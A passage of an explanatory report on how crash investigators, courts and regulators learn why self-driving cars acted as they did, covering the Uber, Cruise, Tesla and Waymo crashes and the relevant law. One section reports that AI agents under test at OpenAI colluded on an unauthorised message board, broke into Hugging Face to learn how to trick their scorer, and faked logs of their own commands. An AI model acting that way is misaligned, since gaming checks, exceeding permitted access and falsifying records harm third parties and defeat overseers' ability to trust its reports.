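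Many of the riders' complaints about transparency concerned the service, not driving decisions. They wanted to know how long they would wait, where the nearest available car was and what condition it was in. One rider saw the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard and didn't know what they meant. Another sat for ten or twenty minutes while two robotaxis blocked each other at a turn. The screen kept showing that there was a car ahead but didn't explain how the deadlock would end.

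Deng and He found a more serious gap in what passengers know about emergencies. On one of their own rides, the car drove so slowly that the researcher panicked and wanted to get out, but could not see an emergency button. The researcher eventually reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong. Another company's cars had an SOS button in an inconspicuous place above the front passenger seat, but the researchers could find no explanation of it. Passengers who can only ask the car to stop need to know how to do that more than they need a reason for each lane change.

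Blind passengers depend more on what the car says than sighted passengers do. In interviews for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people described trusting strangers as part of everyday travel. One said, "We hand over trust to somebody else every day." Their trust had limits, and the paper concludes that timely explanations and consistent behaviour are critical to keeping their confidence. We can learn little about these passengers from experiments in which people spot errors by looking at the road, because someone who can't see whether there is a pedestrian ahead is less likely to notice that an explanation is false.

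### Judging a car's moral choices

An explanation can also reveal a decision that people find unacceptable. *Slam the Brakes* (Wilson and Theodorou, 2019) describes a virtual-reality experiment from the University of Bath in which participants were passengers in a car that had to hit one of two pedestrians. Some believed a human was controlling the car. Others knew it was self-driving but not how it chose. For a third group, the car reported which characteristics of the pedestrians had influenced its choice.

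The car based its decision on occupation, body size and gender. Participants understood the decision significantly better when the car reported these reasons, but they also saw it as less human-like and its behaviour as less intentional. They blamed the self-driving car less than they blamed the human driver. This could help people consider the designers' responsibility, or it could leave nobody feeling responsible.

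Participants were distressed that the car used such attributes at all, and most said they would rather it chose at random, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine website had expressed clear preferences about whom to save. The Bath researchers suspect that virtual reality produces a more emotional response than a questionnaire, and they advise companies not to take crowd-sourced preferences at face value. An explanation that made people like this car would have been worse, because it would have hidden a rule they had good reason to reject.

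### Signals to pedestrians

Lights or text on the outside of a self-driving car can show pedestrians that it is giving way. In one virtual-reality experiment with a car that slowed down, participants made 51% of their crossings before it began to slow, 18% while it was slowing and 31% after it had stopped. Those who waited for the car to stop might cross sooner if it signalled. With practice, however, participants increasingly crossed while the car was still slowing, so people may learn to read its movements without a signal.

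A signal can also be false. In a study published in 2020, Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people each face 50 crossings in a pedestrian simulator. Participants trusted the car more when a display showed that it was yielding. In two of the trials, the display lit up but the car didn't slow down. The first time this happened, 35% of the participants walked into the road. Whether they were used to the display coming on a second before or a second after the car slowed made no significant difference to how many stepped out.

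## What crash investigations needed to know

Crash investigators have to work out what a self-driving car decided days or months earlier, using records that usually belong to the company, whereas passengers and pedestrians mostly want to know what the car will do in the next few seconds. In four well-known crashes, involving Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo, investigators would have had an incomplete or misleading picture of the car's decision if they had known only the outcome.

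### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did, using data that Uber played back at the investigators' request. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph.

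| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
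| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, got the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's engineers had not assigned a crossing goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software could predict their crossing only if it kept recognising them as pedestrians and tracked their movement.

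By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian or stop in time within Uber's limits, which were 7 m/s² for automatic braking and 5 m/s³ for how quickly the braking could build up. When an emergency required exceeding those limits, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

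After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the crash completely. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Braking at once would have made the crash less severe. The car had about 22 metres left when it detected the emergency, and braking at a constant 7 m/s² would have slowed it to about 17 mph by the time it reached the pedestrian. But with Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have been going at over 30 mph. So its best chance to avoid her was in the four seconds before it detected the emergency, when it kept changing how it classified her.

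Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. The forward-facing video alone could make the crash seem almost unavoidable, because the woman appears about 2 seconds before the impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found it much better lit than it looks in the video. In a test at 5 mph, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from about 194 metres away.

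The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't, and her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed that she spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. Zerilli and colleagues cite the unreliability of people's explanations to argue against demanding more from machines than from people. In this case, investigators could correct her explanation because machines had kept records.

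The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the fleet's earlier crashes had given little warning of the software's faults. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the Uber.

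Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allow for jaywalkers and stop delaying emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman from 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. From that distance, the car could have stopped by braking at about 2.3 m/s², a third of the old limit. The result supports the NTSB's account of what went wrong, but Uber ran the test itself, and because it had changed several things at once, the result can't show which change mattered most.

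The investigators could explain the crash from the log of labels and predicted paths, together with the rules Uber's engineers had chosen for using them. They did so without explaining why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the robotaxi could not have predicted this. The robotaxi detected the first collision and slowed slightly just before hitting her.

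After stopping, the robotaxi made the much worse decision to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She was seriously injured but survived. According to Fox Business, Exponent traced the decision to three errors. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. It therefore kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

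The woman's injuries could have come from the first car, the robotaxi's impact or the dragging. Other Cruise cars might have made the same mistake and dragged the next person trapped underneath. But someone who knew only that a human driver had thrown the woman in front of the robotaxi could reasonably have concluded that its software was not to blame.

A video was enough to show that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise had a 45-second recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its dealings with regulators, examined what happened to the video. According to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), Cruise says it tried to send regulators the full video, but they received only part of it because of "internet connectivity issues".

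California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that the department's stated reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The regulators didn't see the whole video, possibly because of a poor connection, and nobody at the meeting told them what the rest of it showed.

Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging became almost as important as the dragging itself. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The federal agencies investigating the company included the Department of Justice, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NHTSA.

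Cruise published the findings in January 2024. A judge at California's utilities commission had already ordered the company to attach Quinn Emanuel's report to a request for approval of a settlement (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the published documents, notes that much of the law firm's 109-page report concerns who knew what and who told whom. Exponent's technical analysis takes up another 86 pages, with some passages redacted.

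Even a published report may not inform many people. Few members of the public would read all 195 pages, and some journalists may not either. Luu read five news stories about the findings, then skimmed the report, and suspected that the writers of four of the stories had not read it, though this is only one reader's impression.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached for it as he approached a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing light. He did not notice a couple standing near their parked car, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

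From the outcome, it appears that a distracted driver missed a stop sign. McGee was responsible for supervising Autopilot, and Tesla argued that he had also overridden it by pressing the accelerator. It is impossible to tell from the crash whether the car failed to detect the couple or detected them and kept going.

The car had recorded the answer. Within about three minutes of the crash, it uploaded a file of video and other data to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025). The article is openly hostile to Tesla, but it bases this account on the trial transcript and forensic evidence from the car's computer. It reports that the police repeatedly tried to get the data and the dispute lasted for years.

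The victims' lawyers eventually recovered the file without Tesla's help by enlisting a hacker, who found it in a copy of the contents of the car's computer. TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* reports that the file had been marked for deletion but was still there. It showed that the system had registered the pedestrians. Experts used the data to make a video reconstruction of what the car had detected as it approached them.

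Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, according to The Spokesman-Review. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the company described its earlier denials as an honest mistake. Whether Tesla hid the file or failed to look for it properly, the injured man and the dead woman's family had to work hard to get a record that the company had received within minutes.

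In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) describes the verdict as a departure from earlier cases, in which Tesla had successfully put the full blame on drivers. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would set back road safety.

It is hard to tell how much the recovered file influenced the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main arguments that Tesla's design was defective: the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and it did too little to make sure they paid attention. Lawyers could make both arguments without the file. But the file ruled out the explanation that the car had failed to detect anyone. It also gave the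 jury reason to doubt what Tesla said about its evidence, which may have affected the punitive damages.

Neither argument about the design required understanding Autopilot's neural networks. An expert could test a car or read Tesla's specifications to find out which roads the system worked on and how long it let a driver ignore the road.

The case also shows why official investigations are not enough for injured people. Even when the NTSB investigates a crash, federal law bars its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, as the agency explains. People who sue therefore need access to the underlying data.

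### Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that Waymo said the child walked to the sidewalk and that the company called 911.

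Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that, in a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at roughly 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference could greatly affect how badly a child is hurt.

Simple arithmetic makes the claim plausible. Suppose the car and the human driver both start at 17 mph and brake at 8 m/s². The car needs about 3.2 metres to slow to 6 mph, and the driver needs about 1.2 metres to slow to 14 mph. The driver therefore starts to brake about 2 metres later, a delay of about 0.26 seconds at 17 mph. A computer could easily react that much faster than a person.

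However, this calculation assumes that the driver was also going 17 mph. A driver who had already slowed to 12 mph because there were children around would have stopped just before reaching the child, even with the same braking and slower reaction. If Waymo's model used the car's starting speed for the human driver, it tested how quickly the car reacted but not whether the car was going too fast.

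This omission is important because the crash happened within two blocks of the school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby (NHTSA, 2026). In January, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of whether the car had been cautious enough in those conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also reviewed the crash with Waymo, and the department said it was working with NHTSA and the NTSB. Both federal agencies had already opened investigations into Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses in Austin.

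To learn why the car approached at 17 mph, investigators would need a record of what it had detected before the child appeared and what speed it had planned. The child's injuries and the speed at impact can't show this. Investigators could rerun the recorded approach without the crossing guard and the other children to check whether the car had slowed down because of their presence. They would still have to judge whether it had slowed down enough.

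The public had much less information. Both the widely reported speeds and the comparison with a human driver came from Waymo. Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash and published its account within a week, which was much better than what Cruise did. But Waymo chose which comparison to publish, and readers of its post could not try a lower starting speed in the model.

### AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

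An incident outside driving shows what investigators can learn from stored reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

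OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test. Each had to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. For many of the agents this was impossible, because the weakness could not be used to get the flag.

The stored messages and reasoning suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag that they had obtained in the wrong way. Someone who saw only that the agents had broken in and taken private data might have assumed that they were stealing the answers.

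The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the flags. Investigators could not have discovered this false assumption from the stolen data. Knowing about it also matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in.

Written reasoning can be unfaithful, as the experiments on driving VLAs found. But Wijk and colleagues could compare the agents' reasoning with more than 70,000 messages and files and with what the agents did. For example, the agents put a lot of work into faking the records of their own commands, which makes sense if they expected the scorer to read them. This agreement between reasoning and behaviour is much better evidence than a single sentence next to a planned path, though it doesn't prove that every stated reason was true.

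The same behaviour made the records less reliable. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries, although those the researchers found were small tests. A car's software should therefore be unable to tamper with the recorder that stores its decisions.

The researchers could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The agents made errors and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though the researchers stated that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

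The researchers could not run the main model behind the attack, so they couldn't test whether changing its situation would change its behaviour. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Whether any case needed a readable model

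| Case | Most useful information | Who had it first |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Log of labels and predicted paths, with the design rules | Uber |
| Cruise | Full video, then the technical analysis | Cruise |
| Benavides | Data file that the car uploaded after the crash | Tesla |
| Santa Monica | Record of the approach, with a way to rerun it | Waymo |
| Hugging Face | Stored messages and written reasoning | OpenAI |

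These investigations relied mostly on stored records, and none required a neural network that people could read. In the Cruise and Tesla cases, the main obstacle was that people outside the companies could not get records that already existed. A more readable model would not have helped them if the company had failed to hand over the video or the data file.

The Uber case comes closest to supporting readable models, because the investigators relied on the labels and predicted paths that the car's modules passed on. With an end-to-end system that logged only images and commands, they would have had to rerun the scene many times to find out what had caused the car's error. This is a good reason for companies to record readable intermediate results, even if the networks that produce them remain opaque.

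These cases may also make records look more useful than they usually are. They became well known partly because investigators or lawyers found out what had happened. A crash that nobody could explain from the logs would be less likely to produce a detailed report or a famous verdict.

Readable design rules could have been more useful before the Uber crash than after it. An inspector who had read them in early 2018 could have seen that the software did not account for jaywalkers, discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed, and delayed emergency braking by a second. She could have asked Uber to fix all three before anyone was hurt. To find such flaws in a learned planner, she would have had to think of testing it with a pedestrian with a bicycle, at night and away from a crosswalk.

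## What the law requires to be recorded, reported and explained

Crash investigations depend mostly on records that a company already holds, so it matters what the law requires the company to record and who can demand to see it. As of late 2026, both depend on where the crash happens. Rules on stored data and crash reports are the most developed, while an injured cyclist has a much weaker claim to an explanation of the car's actions.

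### Safety cases and stored data

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. CTV News reports that the forum adopted the same rules twice because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, which lets a carmaker sell a car approved in one member country in all the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for this. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't. The vote alone therefore places no duty on American companies.

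The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules expects them to enter into force in January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives a much earlier date, but members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object to a new regulation, so January is more plausible.

The regulation contains few pass-or-fail tests for cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and its reports once the cars are on the road. In a safety case like those Waymo makes for its software, the maker might claim that its cars pass cyclists safely, argue that this is because they leave a wide enough gap, and offer the results of thousands of simulated passes as evidence. A regulator could ask why the maker thinks a gap of 0.8 metres is enough.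 The maker submits its safety case to the regulator but doesn't have to publish it.

The cars must also store safety-relevant data. Older UN rules require less. Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, requires a log of when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over. The log can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not what the software detected. Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders, which store data such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), the required data exclude the location, date, time and any information about the user. This protects privacy, but investigators must match the data to the crash by other means.

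One draft of the data rules for automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. In the Uber crash, such images would have covered the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, but they would not have shown the system's changing labels, which explained the crash.

### Crash reports in the United States

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA mostly steps in afterwards, by investigating defects. It therefore needs to hear about crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires makers and operators to report them on this schedule:

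| What happened | Deadline | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user | 5 days | Automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance |
| A vehicle had to be towed away | 5 days | Automated driving only |
| Damage probably above $1,000, or less if the car crashed alone or hit another vehicle or object | 15th of the next month | Automated driving only |

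The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It also covers crashes that the car may have contributed to by the way it drove, even if it touched nothing. It therefore probably covers the pickup truck's fall from a motorway near a stopped Waymo, which Waymo's own comparison doesn't count.

A company that fails to report, or reports untruthfully, risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, so withholding one report for a year could cost about $10 million. The order runs until April 2028. In 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for three more years.

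The reports have two large gaps. One is mileage, which companies don't have to include, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the 22 reports Tesla had filed by July 2026.

The other gap is confidentiality. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company may ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a written account of what happened. These are the most useful parts of the form for an outsider trying to understand a car's decision.

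### What Tesla's narratives revealed

Until May 2026, Tesla was the only operator of automated cars that marked every crash narrative as confidential, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. It then released all 17 narratives. Most of the crashes were not the fault of the automated system, so Tesla had withheld much that was in its favour.

In two of the crashes, however, a remote operator was driving the car. Electrek (2026) describes both. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor inside asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of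 Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither car was carrying passengers, and that remote workers at other companies typically advise the driving software instead of steering the car.

Without the narratives, anyone counting these crashes would have attributed them to Tesla's software. An engineer looking for the cause would have studied the planner, when the problem may have been a delayed video feed or a poorly trained operator. The form has a field for the type of driver, but Tesla had left it blank or entered someone inside the car. Tesla first entered a remote driver there after a third such crash, in Houston.

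The 30-second rule could also leave some crashes of this kind unreported. If a remote operator switched the automation off and drove for a minute before hitting something, the company could argue that the order didn't require a report.

### What California adds

States can require more reporting than NHTSA does. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test automated cars to report any collision causing injury, death or property damage within ten days, and it publishes the reports. The state's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, regularly collects trip data, including mileage. In 2025, the DMV proposed also collecting data on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.

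Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to a company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Before that, an officer who saw one run a red light had nobody to ticket. The notices should create a public record of violations that don't cause a crash, since the federal order doesn't cover those violations.

None of this applied to Tesla's crashes in Austin and Houston, because they happened in Texas.

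### Naming who must answer in Britain

A report is of limited use if nobody is responsible for what it contains. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. If a vehicle travels with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator also has duties.

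A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drove itself. This protection fits the European expert group's warning against making scapegoats of drivers. She still has to take over when the car properly signals her to, and she remains responsible for things like insurance. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to find out what went wrong in the software before she is paid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker.

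The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. A company that told regulators as little as Cruise did the morning after its crash might be prosecuted under a rule like this. Government inspectors will be able to investigate incidents and demand data. Their purpose is to reduce future risk, not to establish blame, so, like the NTSB, they may do little to help someone who wants to sue.

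Most of this is not yet in force. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the full system in the second half of 2027 and to permit small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, expects the UN regulations to help bring self-driving vehicles to British roads.

### Evidence in court in the European Union

In many European countries, a person who sues has no general right to search the other side's files. The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes this for people injured by defective products, and it counts software as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, so the 1985 rules still apply to cars sold earlier.

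Suppose a self-driving car squeezes past a cyclist in Munich and she falls. A medical report and a witness who saw how narrow the gap was may be enough to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's log. The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Otherwise, the company could comply by handing over billions of network weights.

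She still has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury. But the court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury in normal use.

If the case's complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court will then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

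If a company failed to produce the data file in a case like Benavides, a European court could presume that the car was defective, without anyone having to recover the file.

But the directive gives a company a reason to disclose rather than an absolute duty. If the log is embarrassing enough, the company may prefer to accept the presumption and pay, or settle before the court orders anything, and the cyclist may never see the log.

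### The right to an explanation

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

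The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Sending a complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. Engineers get the same kind of answer when they rerun a scene with one thing changed.

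The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. This partly answers Vaassen's worry that trade secrets would defeat the right in practice, because the company can no longer decide alone what to withhold.

It is doubtful that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply when a car brakes or swerves. The lawmakers had other decisions in mind. The examples in the regulation's preamble are an online credit application and automated recruitment, where a computer assesses a particular person. A car's planner estimates where an object will move, and usually neither identifies the people around the car nor needs to. It can still be argued that the rules apply, because the car acts without a human decision, being hit affects a cyclist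 at least as much as being refused a phone contract would, and the camera images are personal data if someone can identify the cyclist from them.

Applying Article 22 to driving would also have strange results. A car can't get a pedestrian's consent before it brakes, and there is no contract with her, so every manoeuvre that seriously affected her would have to be authorised by law. She would usually also have a right to have a person review the decision, but the review would come too late to prevent a collision. These consequences would give a court good reason to read the article more narrowly.

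The cyclist may have more success with a simpler right under Article 15, which also entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If she gives the time and place of the crash, and the company can find her in its recordings, she can ask for the footage of herself. The company may have to blur other people. The footage would show how close the car came to her, but it wouldn't explain why the car came that close.

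### How the EU AI Act treats cars

The EU AI Act of 2024, whose duties apply in stages, adds another right to an explanation in Article 86. If an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in one annex, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The annex also lists safety components used to manage road traffic, but Article 86 excludes them.

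Cars come under a different part of the Act. The EU already requires type approval for vehicles, which means an authority must approve each model before the maker can sell it. To avoid two overlapping systems, lawmakers left AI in type-approved vehicles almost entirely to vehicle law. AI that serves as a safety component of a car can count as high-risk, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules on such systems. Those requirements include automatic logs, clear documentation and human oversight.

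The place to look for these duties is therefore technical rules such as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. This arrangement makes sense because engineers who know about brakes are better placed to regulate a car than legislators writing a law that also covers recruitment software. But type approval takes place between a manufacturer and an authority. It can incorporate the Act's general requirements as logs and documents for specialists, but it has no equivalent of the individual's right in Article 86.

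People in the EU have a right to know why an automated system refused them a loan, but that right probably doesn't cover why a self-driving car hit them.

### What the industry and its critics want changed

The UN rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, but they don't define how to measure this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, and Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products and advocates for consumers, both told NHTSA that the standard needs objective criteria. The UN guidance on how to apply the rules was still a draft in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

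Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about who should check the maker's claims. Consumer Reports wants independent experts or NHTSA itself to assess each safety case, because otherwise the safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the maker alone decides that its cars are safe. The Alliance supports safety cases and urged the United States to vote for the UN rules, but it opposes review before a car goes on the road. It argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff for such reviews, and that long reviews would delay safer cars. It would also let a company's own employees act as the independent reviewers, provided they are organisationally separate from the developers.

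The objection about staff is reasonable, because NHTSA does not have enough people to start reviewing every safety case next year. But internal review has failed before. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the factors that contributed to the death in Tempe, and an outside reviewer would have had less reason than Uber to overlook the inadequacy.

The Alliance is also worried about lawsuits. People who sue a company in American courts can obtain far more of its documents than they could in most other countries, and a safety case would give them a detailed record of every risk the company had considered. The Alliance therefore wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in court. Engineers may well write more candidly if their doubts can't be quoted to a jury. But the same protection could deprive an injured person of the best evidence that a company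 knew about a fault and didn't fix it. The EU has moved in the opposite direction with its new liability rules.

In a similar dispute about data, the Alliance objects that the UN text lets "authorized entities" read a car's stored data without defining who they are or what legal process they need. This criticism is fair on privacy grounds. The missing definition also leaves injured people unsure whether they or their lawyers would qualify.

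The Alliance warns that the UN rules on crash reports would duplicate the American ones and set the threshold for reporting too low. If any medical attention counts, it argues, a company might have to report a crash because someone bought a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports wants the American reports to also include the miles driven, any system failure, and whether a remote worker was assisting or driving. In its survey of 2,228 American adults in January 2026, 89% said that companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. The survey doesn't show that reporting makes cars safer, but the case for including mileage and remote driving doesn't depend on it, because nobody can interpret Tesla's crash reports without that information.

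The UN rules also have a gap on remote assistance, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the topics that the UN working group left for later. In the United States, NHTSA began in July to update its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, and remote assistance is one of the subjects, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Guidance is not binding. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a month earlier NHTSA had withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme on safety and transparency for companies with automated cars.

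Neither side's comments address the trade-off in the cyclist example. No rule described here expressly requires a company to tell the public how much extra risk its cars will impose on a cyclist to save a passenger half a minute. A regulator reviewing a safety case could ask for that figure.
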